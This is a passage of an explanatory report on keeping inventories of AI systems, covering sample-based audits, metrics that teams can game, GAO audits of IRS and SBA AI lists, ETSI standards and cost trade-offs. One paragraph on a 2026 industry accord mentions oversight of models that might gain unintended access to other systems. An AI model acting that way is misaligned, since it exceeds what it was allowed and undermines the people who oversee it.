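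*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

After finding no omissions among 60 services, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of services are missing from the inventory. In this company, that could still be about 60 services. Dividing 3 by the number of services checked quickly gives nearly the same percentage.

If three of the 60 are missing, the best estimate of the missing share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%, or about 12 to 170 services. An auditor who reports only "95% complete" leaves out this range.

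Narrowing the range takes a lot more work:

| Services checked, with no omissions | Largest share that could plausibly be missing |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

The shop has only 14 assets, so it should check all of them. A larger company can check every asset that moves money or reads personal data, and a random sample of the rest. Reporting a single percentage for all assets would give a missing refund key the same weight as a missing spam filter.

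These calculations cover only the services on the list the auditor sampled from. An analyst's private script that appears on no bill or log cannot end up in the sample. One way to test for such gaps is to connect a harmless, unlisted server to the network and see how long the inventory team takes to find it.

### Measures and how people game them

Four measures are enough to follow most of the work between audits:

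| Measure | How to calculate it | How people can game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of running services that are in the inventory | Narrow the definition of an AI service, or sample from the inventory itself | Fix the definition and an independent source beforehand |
| Age of entries | Time since someone last compared each entry with the asset | Confirm every entry in one afternoon without looking | Recheck some newly confirmed entries and count the errors |
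| Time to answer "are we affected?" | Time from the question to a complete, correct answer | Prepare for an announced drill, or give a quick wrong answer | Hold surprise drills for which the auditor knows the answer |
| Overdue debt | Number of entries past their review date, with their exposure | Postpone the date, close the entry without a repair, or never register the debt | Count postponements and test closed entries |

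For the third measure, an auditor might choose a library that three of a company's systems contain and ask the team on an ordinary workday which systems use it. If the team names only two after 25 minutes, the auditor should record the answer as incomplete and keep timing. A measure based only on speed would reward the team for stopping early.

An average can hide entries that nobody has checked for years. If a company checked 90 of its 100 entries last month and has not checked the other ten for three years, the median time since the last check is one month. The company should therefore also report the entries that have gone longest without a check.

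The amount of overdue technical debt is the easiest measure to misread, because a team that searches thoroughly for shortcuts will record more of them and may look worse than a team that doesn't search. If managers tie bonuses to a low figure, teams will probably record fewer shortcuts without making their systems safer.

### Audits of US government lists

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020, and their lists are a rare public test of whether organisations can keep such records. Each entry describes a "use case", meaning AI applied to a particular need, so it may cover several models. The lists serve public oversight more than security, but they fail in similar ways to security inventories.

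GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the first round of agencies' lists of AI use cases. Twenty of 23 agencies submitted lists, with 1,241 use cases in total, but only five gave complete information for every entry. Agencies omitted the stage of development for 346 entries (28%) and, for another 151, gave a stage that was not among the permitted choices, such as "FDA approved". Nine agencies included a total of 277 research projects that the instructions excluded, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

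All these errors were in entries that agencies had submitted, so the figures do not show how much AI the agencies left out. The Small Business Administration, for example, told GAO that it had no AI uses. According to ExecutiveGov, a senator asked the agency in 2024 why it had not reported certain uses, although it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes. MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* reports that the agency published its first list, with seven uses, in March 2026.

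A later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose internal list of AI uses had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. The auditors checked the entries for blank fields, duplicates and inconsistent dates. They also read other documents and interviewed officials to find AI missing from the list.

Sixty-two entries had at least one problem. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% lacked a status or stage of development. Many had been in use or development long before they appeared on the list. Work on a tool to monitor the agency's own staff for possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the tool was not on the list until June 2025.

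Most of the omissions GAO found were in contracts. The IRS had left out AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials said they hadn't known the company was using it. Criminal investigators had left out several contracted tools, partly because they found the rules unclear and possibly because they worried about revealing sensitive information. Procurement staff had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI. They said a keyword search could miss some uses because contracts often describe the result the agency wants without naming the technology.

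GAO's examples prove that the list was incomplete, but they can't be used to estimate what share was missing because GAO did not choose systems at random. GAO also did not verify every entry.

The IRS stopped its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. Officials then accepted inventory entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because they preferred a partial entry to none. That is reasonable for incident response, since the team would at least know whom to call. But an organisation should judge its inventory by both coverage and completeness, because requiring every field might discourage people from submitting entries, and accepting partial entries leaves more blanks.

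GAO and the IRS disagreed about how many uses the list contained. One entry covered both a tool for translating computer code and a separate chatbot for answering questions about the code. GAO wanted two entries because the tools worked independently, but the IRS considered them part of one use. For a security inventory, GAO's approach is better because the agency might need to switch off one tool and keep the other.

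The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and clarified its policy on contracted and sensitive AI in February 2026. The two audits used different methods on different agencies, so they do not show whether federal lists have improved overall. The Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 list as evidence of progress, but GAO found that gaps remained. Keeping the lists up to date is also getting harder, because the number of AI uses that 11 agencies reported rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO.

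### Conformance assessment and outside auditors

An organisation that claims to meet ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, needs a way to prove it. ETSI refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard's provisions. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described TS 104 216 as still in development in January 2026.

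Such an assessment covers inventories and documentation, because the standard has requirements for them, but not a debt register. The standard requires a "comprehensive" inventory but sets no limit on omissions, so an assessor has to decide whether three missing services out of 60 is a failure. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company. A useful assessment report would give the sample, its source and the errors found, as well as the verdict.

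Any assessment also goes out of date. The shop might pass in March and retrain its model in April. ETSI (2026) considers audits at a single point in time insufficient for AI systems that keep changing, and its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* sets out a method for automated, ongoing assessment. Software is good at checking hashes, versions and expiry dates every day, but less useful for finding out whether the listed owner has the authority to switch off the refund tool.

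Six companies agreed to outside audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

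Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a voluntary accord under which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Each company also has to ensure that its models do not gain access to other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

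Neither account mentions asset inventories, model documentation or technical debt, so these audits may not cover them. An auditor may still need some of the records. For example, an auditor needs a complete list of models in training and deployment to judge whether a company monitors them all. But the auditor could approve the monitoring without checking where the training data came from. A customer who wants assurance about a supplier's records should ask to see the scope of the audit, because a supplier can be audited without anyone checking those records.

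### Do better records lead to fewer breaches?

Accurate records could still make no difference to the number of breaches or the losses they cause. Insurers seem well placed to find out, because they ask customers about their security and later see their claims. A simple comparison can mislead, though. Suppose an insurer has the following results for 1,000 companies:

| Companies that suffered a breach | With an inventory | Without an inventory |
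|---|---|---|
| Companies with a security team | 9 of 300 (3%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Companies without a security team | 9 of 100 (9%) | 45 of 500 (9%) |
| All companies | 18 of 400 (4.5%) | 48 of 600 (8%) |

In this invented example, keeping an inventory has no effect on the breach rate. The rate is 3% among companies with a security team and 9% among the others, whether or not they keep an inventory. In the bottom row, the rate is nearly 50% lower for companies with an inventory because they are more likely to have a security team.

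An insurer can adjust for a factor only if it has asked about it. Claims data also leave out breaches that nobody noticed and losses too small to claim. Answers to "do you keep an inventory?" are a weak measure because a company with a three-year-old spreadsheet can truthfully say yes.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a company with good logs and a complete inventory may discover and report breaches that a careless company would miss. Breach surveys have the same problem, and IBM's includes no unbreached companies for comparison.

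A randomised trial would avoid most of this, but it would have to be very large. If 5% of companies suffer a breach each year and better records cut that to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If records halved the rate to 2.5%, the trial would still need about 900 companies in each group. A more practical trial could introduce the records in randomly chosen divisions of a large company and measure how long each division takes to find and repair a faulty component. It would test whether the records speed up this work, which is how they are supposed to help, but it would not prove that breaches fall.

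Research on how many companies have adopted SBOMs cannot show whether SBOMs reduce risk, because a company can produce the files and never search them. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that SBOM users had no significant advantage during the Log4j incident. That finding comes closer to measuring results, but it reflects the incomplete SBOMs of 2021.

Individual incidents give better evidence than surveys of how a record can help. For example, a lock file with hashes would have kept the malicious LiteLLM versions off a machine. But public incidents are a skewed sample, because nobody writes a report when a company's inventory lets it patch a server before anyone attacks it.

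### The argument about cost

Sceptics can point to the time it takes to keep an inventory accurate. If a company has 3,000 assets and their owners spend ten minutes a quarter checking each entry, the checks take 2,000 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job.

Supporters can point to the time that accurate records might save in an emergency. One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw. If accurate records had saved a tenth of that time, the hours saved would have covered about 20 months of upkeep at the company above. However, that fraction is a guess, and most companies do not face a flaw on that scale every 20 months. The financial case therefore depends on smaller, more frequent uses, such as handling routine updates and staff departures.

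The IRS audit also supports the complaint that records go out of date when money is short, since the agency suspended its quality reviews when it lost staff. GAO acknowledged that reviewing existing entries takes resources, and suggested requiring key fields at submission so that officials could decide which entries to review first. Automatic updates would also help, though they can't supply facts that nobody recorded.

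The other complaint is that organisations keep records to satisfy an inspector and then ignore them. The IRS did some of its checking when a reporting deadline was close. But the records could also have helped it avoid duplicate work. Two business units had built similar tools for analysing the same tax form, and officials said they might have avoided the expense if they had known about the other tool sooner. The list could help only if staff consulted it, and IRS policy did not require them to do so before starting a new project.

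Much of the disagreement over what to record is easier to settle if a company asks which facts it could recover later. Staff time is better spent recording facts it could not recover, such as when someone downloaded a training file or why a developer gave a tool full access to payments. These take a minute to write down on the day. There is little reason to pay people to type a list of cloud servers, because the company can rebuild it in an hour by running a scan.

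A company can also cut fields that nobody used in a year of drills and incidents, as long as it could recover the information if necessary. The sceptics are right that filling in a 50-field form is a bad use of engineers' time, but dropping the form entirely would be a mistake if the company needs five of those fields during an out-of-hours incident.

### Where a small organisation can start

A company with a few employees and one AI system does not need an audit department or a full AI bill of materials. It could start with these jobs, in this order:

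1. **List what could do the most harm.** Include anything that strangers can reach, that moves money or that reads personal data. For each item, write down who can switch it off and how.
2. **Cancel and restrict keys.** Get the list of active keys from each supplier, cancel any that nobody can explain, and reduce the permissions of the rest.
3. **Put limits in the tools.** A payment cap in the refund tool works even when all the records are wrong.
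4. **Fix versions and keep a good copy.** Use lock files with hashes, request dated versions of outside models, and store one working release where an intruder cannot change it.
5. **Write down facts that will be hard to recover.** These include the source and date of training data, the reason for each shortcut, and the date on which someone will review it.
6. **Hold a drill twice a year.** Pick a component, ask "are we affected?", and correct whatever was missing from the answer.

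A spreadsheet is enough for all of this. The second job often finds forgotten systems, so it is also a rough check on the first. A company that only buys AI tools can skip the parts about training and instead record what data each tool receives, which account controls it, and whom to contact at the supplier.

A company that later wants to follow EN 304 223 can find examples of how to implement it in ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). More detailed records are worth keeping when a customer or a law requires them, or when a drill shows that people can no longer get a complete answer from the spreadsheet.
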